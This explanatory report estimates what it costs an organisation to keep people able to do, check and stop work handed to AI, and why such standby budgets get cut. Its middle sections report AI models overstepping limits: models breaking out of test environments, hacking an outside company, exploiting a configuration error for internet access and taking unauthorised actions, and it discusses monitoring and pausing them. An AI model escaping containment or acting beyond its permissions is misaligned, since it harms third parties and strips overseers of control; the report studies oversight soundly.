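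In the example, a person who practices every month for a total of 96 hours a year handles about 530 cases, or 44 a month. All 30 people together handle about 16,000 cases, 1.6% of the total. A newcomer who had to handle 500 cases before getting access to the AI would need about 90 hours at an experienced person's pace, but would probably take much longer.

People can meet a quota that only counts cases by choosing easy ones, so the organisation also has to specify the difficulty. The versions also train different skills. Shell's rule gives people practice at framing a problem but not necessarily at solving it. Committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer gives workers practice in the whole task, unless they guess just to see the answer sooner.

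Singh and colleagues mention these measures in a footnote and do not test them, so there is little evidence about how large a quota should be. They also cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw staff losing skills, and more than 60% expected this to become a real threat within three to five years. This concern may help explain the quotas, but the survey did not measure skill.

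### Oversight competence

Suppose people check a random 2% of the AI's cases, or 20,000 a year, at 15 minutes each. The reviewer spends about 11 minutes working through the case by hand and about four comparing the result with the AI's and recording any difference. The checks take 5,000 hours a year, or 2.8 FTE.

This staffing cost is proportional to the number of cases and the length of each check. If each check took an hour instead of 15 minutes, the cost would be 11.1 FTE.

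Checking can cost more than doing the work. The organisation would need 139 people to check every case, compared with the 100 who used to handle them all, and it would save no labour if it had to check more than 72% of cases. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that when a task has serious consequences, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that it is cheaper to give the work to a person. They expect the problem to be worst for tasks whose results are expensive to verify, such as open-ended research, and mildest for tasks a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs.

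Checking a sample afterwards also doesn't help if the AI has already done something irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. A person may have to approve such actions in advance. If 5% of cases involve them, the approvals take 6.9 FTE a year, two and a half times as much as checking the 2% sample.

An organisation that wants to know only the overall error rate can check the 3,000 random cases given by the rule of three, which takes 0.4 FTE. But if the supplier updates the AI monthly and people check each version, the work rises to 5 FTE, more than the 2% sample requires.

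The organisation also has to decide whether to use a new version before people have finished checking it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is testing a delay. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This gives its researchers time to study the model. In the example, 30 people could check 3,000 cases from a new version in two weeks if each spent 25 hours.

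Reviewers may also stop paying attention. If the AI gets one case in 1,000 wrong, the 20,000 checks contain about 20 errors, so each of 30 reviewers would see one about every 18 months. Singh and colleagues cite a model by Bastani and Cachon (2025) in which motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as AI becomes more reliable, to the point that a firm may prefer a less reliable system.

Planting known errors among the cases is probably cheaper. If one check in 50 were a planted error, each reviewer would see about 13 a year, and the 400 extra checks would take 100 hours, less than 0.1 FTE. The organisation would also learn what share of errors its reviewers catch.

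Software can do some of the monitoring. OpenAI uses automated systems to watch its advanced models for signs of unauthorised access or data theft. These systems add an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing they monitor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This cost also grows with volume, and people still have to decide how to respond to the alerts.

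### Why reviewers need manual skill

A reviewer who can no longer handle a case is likely to miss errors in the AI's answer. If reviewers miss half of the errors, the organisation needs about twice as many checks to be equally sure of the error rate, which requires an extra 2.8 FTE. Monthly practice for all 30 people takes 1.6 FTE. Practice also protects better, because reviewers cannot find a type of error that none of them recognise, however many cases they check.

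The oversight budget can cover much of this practice. If the 30 people share the 20,000 checks, each spends 167 hours a year on them, including 120 hours handling cases by hand. That is more than the 96 hours a year they would spend in monthly practice sessions, so the 2% sample could replace most of those sessions. Most randomly sampled cases are easy, though, so the 30 people may still need a few days a year of practice on difficult ones.

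This saving depends on reviewers working through each case before they see the AI's answer. Seeing that answer first may also make them worse at judging it. Singh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and co-workers, in which AI made consultants more productive on tasks within its abilities but worse on tasks beyond them, because the consultants anchored on its output.

### Shutdown competence

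One seat staffed round the clock takes about 4.9 FTE, whether the AI handles a thousand cases a year or ten million. If the organisation instead pays employees 10% of the normal wage for each hour on call at home, cover for the whole year costs about as much as 0.5 FTE.

Whether on-call cover is good enough depends on how much damage the AI can do before somebody responds. OpenAI's monitoring gives an idea of a realistic delay. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

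In the example, the AI handles about 114 cases in that hour, and if 5% of cases are irreversible, that includes about six of them. An organisation that can tolerate six bad payments can probably rely on an on-call employee, but one whose AI controls a chemical plant cannot.

OpenAI's rule also gives staff the authority to stop the system without first proving that something is wrong, because the pause is the default unless they can show that the alert is false. This protects people who act on incomplete information, but it makes the consequences of poor judgement more serious.

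Suppose the example function gets one false alert a week, and each needless stop lasts a day. Someone who can't tell false alerts from real ones would stop it 52 times a year, delaying 14 FTE worth of work. Someone who recognises nine in ten of the false alerts would delay only 1.4 FTE worth. An organisation that relies on an untrained person to decide when to stop the function saves on training but may lose much more in output.

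Poor judgement can also mean failing to stop a system. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A reviewer checking every eight hours could have cut short even the briefest session, but only if they realised the systems were real. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, so a reviewer might reasonably have assumed the systems were simulated.

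### What stopping involved at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training and testing in August and September 2026. Their experience suggests that keeping someone on hand to stop the work is a small part of the cost of shutdown competence.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks afterward, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it planned to release. It also stopped research tasks in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet.

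Restarting was harder than stopping. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI built a more restricted way to run code and assessed each task before allowing it to resume. In mid-August a significant number of tasks were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The stricter security took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays, but OpenAI did not quantify them.

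OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October.

Anthropic paused some of its training at about the same time, after its models took unauthorised actions. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. A company's own estimate of its chance of needing a shutdown may therefore be too low.

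On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the start of pre-training for its next major model from November to January 2027. In pre-training, a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay of at least six weeks was not a response to a particular incident, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

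According to Mynavi News, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if the improvements were not good enough by January.

If 100 people spend six weeks on such repairs, their work adds up to 11.5 FTE for a year, more than twice the staffing needed for a round-the-clock seat. The real number is probably higher, since Anthropic did not say that these people would return to their old jobs after six weeks.

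The computing costs are harder to estimate. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Leaving all of its computers idle for six weeks would have wasted about $2 billion. The true figure must be far lower, because much of that computing serves customers and Anthropic could use the rest for other research. Still, at $200,000 per employee, a round-the-clock seat costs about $1 million a year, which Anthropic spends on computing in half an hour.

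Losing ground to competitors could cost a company more than leaving its computers idle. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in presenting Anthropic as willing to make sacrifices, and he did not estimate their cost in that passage.

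*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when pre-training was supposed to start or when it will. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

These pauses are an imperfect guide for an organisation that uses AI to process claims. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped research and training, so their main loss was time. They also had to fix serious security problems before they could resume. A claims department whose AI breaks after an update might restore the previous version within an hour, if it kept a copy and someone knows how.

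### The cost of standing still

If the example function stopped for as long as the AI companies paused, the backlog would soon cost more than employing the staff who can shut the function down. The table values each case at the cost of the labour it used to take.

| Length of the stop | Work not done, in FTE | Work not done if 30 people handle cases by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 3.0 | 2.1 |
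| 14 days (OpenAI, August) | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's delay) | 11.5 | 8.1 |

The loss is smaller if the cases can wait, because the AI can clear the backlog once it is running again. It could be much larger if the cases are urgent. A late insurance payment, for example, might lead to penalties and complaints that cost ten times as much as the 11 minutes of work.

The manual reserve saves less than the difference between the last two columns, because the 30 people have to leave their other jobs to help. If a case is worth only the labour it takes, the organisation gains nothing by moving them. If a missed case costs ten times its labour, the reserve saves about 0.74 FTE for each day the AI is down. In that case, since monthly practice and training replacements cost 3.1 FTE a year, the reserve is worth keeping by the break-even rule if the AI is down for more than about four days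 in an average year.

### The three costs side by side

The next table compares the estimated costs of the three competences for the example function and for one ten times larger, in which 1,000 people used to handle ten million cases a year. In both, the organisation keeps enough people to handle 30% of cases by hand, and those people hold other jobs.

The low estimate assumes six days of practice a year for former staff who need no new training, 3,000 checks a year and an on-call employee who can stop the system. The middle estimate assumes monthly practice, training for replacements, checks on 2% of cases and a seat staffed around the clock. In the high estimate, people practise one week in six and check 5% of cases, and the people who fill the seat also train one week in six.

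| Yearly cost in FTE | 1 million cases: low | Middle | High | 10 million cases: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual: practice | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 50.0 |
| Manual: training replacements | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Oversight | 0.4 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 27.8 | 69.4 |
| Shutdown | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Total | 1.7 | 10.8 | 19.2 | 8.9 | 63.7 | 140.2 |
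| Share of former payroll | 1.7% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 0.9% | 6.4% | 14.0% |

The totals leave out simulators, organisers and downtime. An organiser and some equipment could easily add 1.5 FTE, nearly doubling the low estimate for the smaller function.

In the middle scenario, shutdown competence is the largest cost at a million cases and the smallest at ten million, because one person can stop a large system as easily as a small one. The cost of manual competence grows with the number of cases, because handling the same share of ten times as many cases takes ten times as many people.

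The cost of oversight grows with the size of the function only if the organisation checks a fixed percentage of cases. If 20,000 checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 in 6,700, so a large organisation should ask what more it would learn before paying for 200,000 checks a year. One good reason for doing more checks is that the function handles many kinds of cases and the AI may be much worse at some of them. A separate sample of 3,000 for each of 20 kinds would take 60,000 checks, or 8.3 FTE.

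The following table changes one assumption at a time in the middle case for a million cases.

| Change | Effect on the total of 10.8 FTE |
|---|---|
| The 30 people have no other jobs | +28 |
| Keep enough people to handle every case, not 30% | +7 |
| Check 5% of cases instead of 2% | +4 |
| Practise one week in six instead of monthly | +3 |
| Count the checks as practice | −2 |
| Have the people in the round-the-clock seat do the checks | −3 |
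| Replace the round-the-clock seat with an on-call employee | −4 |

The total depends most on the assumption that the 30 people have useful work to do elsewhere. The shipyards RAND studied had the same problem with their submarine designers, whom they could keep only by finding them something to do. If the 30 people don't have useful work elsewhere, the total more than triples, and no saving on training or sampling makes up for it.

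The savings in the last three rows cannot all be added together. The seat is occupied for 8,760 hours a year and checking takes only 5,000, so the people who fill it could do all the checks between alerts. That would also occupy them during quiet shifts and keep them good at recognising errors. But only about five people would then get practice from the checks, instead of 30, and the other 25 would need separate sessions. An organisation that mainly fears a dangerous error should probably give the checks to the people in the seat, and one that mainly fears a long outage should probably spread them among the reserve.

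The larger function in the comparison once had 1,000 employees. If a function had instead started with 100 employees and its caseload had grown tenfold because AI made each case cheaper, handling 30% of the cases by hand would take 300 people, three times as many as ever did the job.

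## Why standby budgets get cut

In the example function with a million cases a year, standby capacity required 10.8 FTE in the middle estimate and 1.7 in the low one. A manager who cuts standby staff from the middle estimate to the low one saves about nine salaries in the first year, and if the AI keeps working, hardly anyone notices. Researchers have several explanations for such cuts, some based on field studies and election results, others only on mathematical models. A cut can also be the right decision, as it probably was when airlines stopped carrying flight engineers.

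### Output rises before skill falls

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, semiconductors and cars to explain why companies so often fail to benefit from programmes to improve quality and maintenance. Repenning and Sterman argue that output depends on the hours people spend producing and on capability, which is how much they produce per hour. Capability declines unless people spend some of their time on maintenance, training and improvement.

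A manager who is short of output can take hours away from the upkeep of standby capacity. Output rises at once because people spend more time producing, and capability declines only after what Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". When output eventually drops, the manager is short again and cuts upkeep further.

Managers may also mistake skipped training and maintenance for harder work. Suppose a manager presses staff for six more productive hours a week each, and they find two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. The manager sees only the total and concludes that the staff had been slacking. Companies also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects over people who prevent the failures.

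Standby practice is probably even easier to neglect than maintenance. Stopping the monthly sessions in the example function saves 1.6 FTE a year. The 30 people lose accuracy month by month, but output doesn't change because the AI is doing the work. If the AI fails once in 27 years on average, about 83% of managers who stop the sessions will see no failure in the next five years. Most of them will conclude that the practice was a waste of money, even if it was worth the money.

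The theory first came from two improvement programmes at one carmaker, and the evidence is mainly interviews and company records. Repenning and Sterman did not count how often firms that cut maintenance ended up better off, so they cannot show that such cuts are usually mistakes. A later paper, *The Capability Trap*, applies the idea to the collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis and to American health care, but recognising the pattern after a failure is easier than using it to predict a failure.

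### Voters reward relief more than preparation

Elections provide better data on whether people reward prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in about 3,100 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings. Relief spending pays for damage after a disaster, while preparedness spending pays for measures such as flood control and emergency planning beforehand.

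| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Change in the governing party's vote when county spending rises from $1 to $10 a person | +0.77 percentage points | No detectable change |
| Reduction in later damage per dollar spent | None detectable | $7.37 within one election cycle |

The president's party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 spent on relief. It gained none from preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of damage in total, assuming a 4% interest rate and a benefit that shrinks by 6% a year. The government shifted its spending toward relief, which voters rewarded, from 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election, or 1 cent excluding a grant programme for firefighters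 that mostly concerned terrorism.

The $7.37 estimate has a statistical margin of error from about $1.60 to $13, so preparedness still paid for itself at the low end. It is also an average, and the next project may be worth less than the ones the government has already chosen.

Why voters behaved this way is less clear. They rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not money for clearing debris or repairing public property. If they had simply failed to notice avoided losses, they should have rewarded all relief, because relief is easy to see. Perhaps voters like receiving cheques, but only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to test that. Voters were not especially short-sighted, since spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over the previous three years.

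People may support prevention if they know what it does. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that found people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information about its benefits, not because they lacked experience of disasters. In the late 1990s the US government gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for a highly visible preparedness programme called Project Impact. Between 1996 and 2000, the governing party's vote share changed by 1.9 points more in its favour in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

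A disaster can also create support for prevention, but it may not last. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller. Similarly, Congress ordered new pilot training rules after the Colgan crash, but the FAA finalised only some of those it had planned.

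A standby team has the same problem as a levee, because the people who pay for it cannot observe what would have happened without it. Boards and managers face this problem even though they can ask for figures that voters never see.

### Cost pressure and the safety limit

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a broader explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), which describes an organisation as working within three limits. It goes bankrupt if costs rise too far, its staff cannot cope if the workload rises too far, and it has an accident if its practices become too unsafe. Managers try to cut costs, and staff look for easier ways to work. Both pressures push daily practice towards the safety limit, and nobody knows exactly where it is.

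Backup protections make the limit harder to see. If one person skips a check and another safeguard catches the error, no accident follows, so skipping the check becomes normal. Rasmussen's examples include the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer responsible for checking them had gone to the bridge, and the captain had no light to show that they were open.

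The code reviews that He and colleagues studied fit this description, because people skipped more of them as output rose and developers did not reverse more changes afterwards. This could mean that practice was drifting towards an unseen limit, or that many of the reviews had been unnecessary.

Rasmussen's model does not distinguish these cases, because it has no measure of how close an organisation is to the limit. It is also easy to fit to any accident afterwards. Cost pressure does not always reduce safety. American airlines have competed hard on price since the government stopped setting fares in 1978, and their accident rate has fallen.

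### Managers with short horizons

A manager may understand all of this and still cut. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a manager who decides how much of a worker's task to hand to AI and knows exactly how much skill the worker will lose. Skill changes each year by

**κ × [(1 − u) × M − S]**

If the share of work a worker does with AI stays constant, their skill eventually settles at (1 − u) × M, where u is that share and M is the most skill they could have. A worker who uses AI for half the work ends up with half of their potential skill.

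A manager gets the extra output from AI right away, while workers lose skill gradually over years. In one numerical example, a worker planning a ten-year career would use AI for 14% of the work and settle at 86% of full skill. A manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26%, and the worker settles at 75%.

Their formulas also show when adopting AI reduces output in the long run. The table applies them to a tool that helps novices and experts equally, with κ at 0.3 a year. It gives the gain from handing over the easiest tasks relative to a fully skilled worker's unaided output, which is set at 1.

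| Planning horizon | Uses AI if the gain is above | Long-run output rises only if the gain is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Three years | 0.48 | 1.52 |

Between the two thresholds, the decision-maker adopts AI knowing that output will eventually be lower than before. This can be reasonable because the early gains may be worth more than the later loss. But the range is twice as wide for the manager with the three-year horizon, and the result affects the worker for longer than it affects the manager.

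The model uses illustrative numbers, and Caosun and Aral did not test it on real managers. It assumes that using AI always erodes skill. It also leaves out breakdowns, so skill affects only everyday output. Skill would be worth more if the model included failures in which people had to work without the AI, but a manager who expected to leave before the first failure would still ignore most of that value.

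*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that the AI cannot handle. In its example, a low-skilled worker earns a reward of 15 by giving a training task to the AI and 10 by doing it by hand, but doing it by hand is the best choice in the long run. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a skilled person earns 100 on a task the AI cannot handle. The equivalent question for a standby budget is how much a failure would cost.

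Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors become seniors only by practising on tasks that the AI does not cover, which become scarcer as the AI improves. In the main scenario the firm loses no output until 2032, when it starts to run short of seniors. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050, but the firm's capacity for work that the AI does not cover falls 41% by 2035 and 79% by 2050.

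The saving from cutting a standby budget appears in the accounts immediately, but most of the loss never does, because accounts record output and not what staff could do. Catrinescu estimates that workers paid 93% of the cost of building the skills that the AI replaces. A firm may easily neglect skills it mostly did not pay for, especially since workers can take them when they leave.

These figures are projections from a working paper. Catrinescu assumed a path for AI adoption instead of estimating it, and describes the rate at which AI absorbs expert judgement as the least certain number in the model. So the dates are much less reliable than the general point that capability can fall for years before output does.

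### Insurance that does not reward skill

Insurers could make it expensive to neglect practice by charging more to organisations whose staff have lost their skills. Suppose a thousand jobs contain ten AI errors, and each error that staff miss costs €10,000. A firm that spends €25,000 on practice catches nine of the ten, while one that spends nothing catches five. The table shows each firm's total cost in a large market with equal numbers of both kinds of firm, if insurers cover every loss and make no profit.

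| | Keeps staff in practice | Lets skills lapse |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | €35,000 | €50,000 |
| Insurer charges every firm the same | €55,000 | €30,000 |
| Insurer checks skill and sets the price accordingly | €35,000 | €50,000 |

Practice is worth paying for in the first and third cases. In the second, a firm that stops practising saves €25,000 and its premium barely changes.

Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models this problem in more detail for professional firms such as radiology groups and translation agencies. Clients cannot judge such a firm by its reports, because AI can write a convincing report for anyone. A skilled firm can instead promise to compensate clients for errors, which costs it less than it would cost an unskilled competitor. But clients believe the promise only up to the amount they could collect from the firm and its insurer.

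More insurance might seem to make the promise more useful. In Bauer's model, the range of jobs for which one promise separates skilled firms from unskilled ones is proportional to

**W + (1 + λ) × q × K**

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the amount the insurer can pay, λ is the insurer's mark-up, and q is how reliably its audits detect skill. With €1 million of its own capital, €10 million of insurance and a 20% mark-up, a firm gets a value of 1 without audits, 7 if audits detect skill half the time and 13 if they always do. If q is zero, adding more insurance makes no difference to the width of the range. It only moves the range towards larger jobs.

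Bauer works for a compliance consultancy, and the paper has no data from insurers. In the model, audits can also go too far, because clients who learn the results can tell who is skilled without relying on the firm's promise. Some insurers already check skill. Insurers of small business aircraft, for example, commonly require pilots to attend simulator training every year. That is easy because aviation has standard courses and tests, which most work that organisations hand to AI lacks.

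### The flight engineer

The strongest case for cutting standby budgets comes from airliner cockpits. Many large airliners of the 1950s and 1960s carried a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure from a separate panel. Until 1965, US rules required one on aircraft heavier than 80,000 pounds. After that, the FAA considered the crew's workload instead of the aircraft's weight. The Douglas DC-9 and Boeing 737 entered service in the 1960s with cockpits for two pilots.

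When manufacturers designed larger jets for two pilots, the main American pilots' union objected. In July 1981, a task force appointed by President Reagan reported that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. The accident record did not show that jets with two-person crews were more dangerous than those with three.

A third crew member had also failed to prevent some well-known accidents. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar, including its flight engineer, were so busy with a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending into the Everglades. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, although the flight engineer had mentioned that fuel was low.

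The later record is consistent with the task force's conclusion. The Boeing 747-400, which dropped the flight engineer, has had far fewer fatal crashes per flight than the 747s that carried one. But it was also a newer aircraft with better engines and warning systems, so the comparison cannot show whether a third crew member would have made it even safer, though it suggests that any benefit was small. At $250 an hour, a flight engineer would cost $875,000 a year on an aircraft that flies 3,500 hours.

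### When a cut is sound

By the break-even rule, cutting flight engineers was probably sound because they no longer did much to reduce the loss from a failure. New aircraft monitored their own systems and displayed faults on screens, with instructions that two pilots could follow. Airlines could justify the cut without assuming that failures would be rare.

An organisation that cuts its standby staff because the AI has never failed makes the same assumption, usually on the evidence of only a few years. The task force could draw on millions of flights by two-pilot jets, but a company rarely has a comparable record for its own AI system.

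It also helps if the cut is easy to reverse or applies only where it is justified. Airlines kept flight engineers on older aircraft until those aircraft were retired or converted, so two pilots did not suddenly have to do a job designed for three people. A claims department could similarly end manual practice for simple claims first and keep it for disputed ones.

The calculation should include losses to other people. Suppose a standby team costs €1 million a year and, in a failure, would save the organisation €10 million and its customers another €40 million. The team breaks even at a 10% yearly chance of failure if only the organisation's losses count, but at 2% if customers' losses count too. If the real chance is 5%, cutting the team saves the organisation an average of €0.5 million a year and costs its customers €2 million.

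Removing the flight engineer is a poor precedent for removing the second pilot. Cutting the crew from three people to two still left someone awake to check the person flying, which is impossible with only one pilot awake. Similarly, cutting AI reviewers from ten to five may do little harm, but removing the last reviewer ends the checking.

### Functions with and without a legal minimum

Law decides how far many of these cuts can go.

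| Function | Legal minimum | What happened to standby capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial jets | Two pilots, with recurrent training | Still two, while manufacturers seek approval for one pilot to fly the cruise alone |
| Existing US reactors | Licensed operators on every shift, with requalification | Crews remain, though one operator complained of minimum staffing and long hours |
| Pennsylvania vote counts | Hand count of 2% of ballots or 2,000 | Counties still count by hand |
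| Code review at the company He and colleagues studied | None | Share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68% |
| Customer service at Klarna | None | The company relied heavily on AI, then began recruiting people again |

The table does not prove that the law made the difference. Governments tend to set minimums where mistakes kill people, and airlines and power companies would have good reasons to be careful anyway. Better evidence is that airlines stopped employing flight engineers on new aircraft once the rules allowed it. Without a minimum, airlines would probably also have cut training, some more than others, and those that spent least could have offered lower fares.

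Having no minimum level of human standby capacity can be reasonable where staff are quick to replace, as at Klarna. The argument for a minimum is much stronger where skills take years to rebuild and people outside the organization bear the loss, as in breast screening.

### Remedies

Legal minimums counter both cost pressure and short horizons, because managers cannot trade them away and competitors have to meet them too. But a legal minimum may protect the wrong thing. The 80,000-pound rule tied crew size to an aircraft's weight, which is only loosely related to crew workload. A staffing minimum also does not specify skill, and it can become the normal staffing level. The EU's AI Act sets no minimum for manual competence.

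A ring-fenced budget, which managers cannot spend on anything else, is easier to introduce because it needs no new law. RAND's proposal to fund a core of naval designers separately from submarine programmes would have worked this way. Ring-fencing protects the money from the yearly search for savings, but not from inflation or growth in the AI's caseload. A budget set per case would grow with the caseload but would overpay for shutdown cover.

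Neither remedy shows whether the staff can still do the work. Caosun and Aral recommend testing people periodically without AI. In the example function, giving each of the 30 people a four-hour test once a year, with one assessor per person, would take 240 hours. That is 0.13 FTE, less than a tenth of the staff time needed for monthly practice. The organisation could also switch the AI off for a day and have the 30 people handle the most urgent cases, which would take another 240 hours and delay the rest.

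Test results would also make the other remedies work better. They would let a board see skill falling while output is still rising, which ordinary accounts do not show. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's bonus to the later skills of the people they supervised, and taking it back if those skills decline. That would encourage managers to think further ahead, but it could punish them for losses that a successor caused. Managers might also train people only for the test, so the tests should include unfamiliar faults, which experienced pilots struggled with in Casner and colleagues' experiment.

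Insurers could use the same results to set prices. This would solve the problem in Bauer's model, and insurers would not have to send their own auditors to every client. They have little reason to pay for this while AI failures and claims are rare. Some are avoiding the risk instead. According to Bauer, general liability policies began to include exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion gives a firm a stronger reason to keep its staff in practice, because the firm must pay for the errors they miss. But it does not help customers if the firm goes bankrupt.

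Where a function's failure would seriously harm outsiders, a good rule would specify what people must be able to do, such as handle a stated number of urgent cases within a day of the AI failing, and require regular tests of that ability. Canada's nuclear staffing rules come close to this, since they start from the accidents a crew must be able to handle. Such a rule would also let an organisation cut staff if it redesigned its system so that a smaller team could pass the test.
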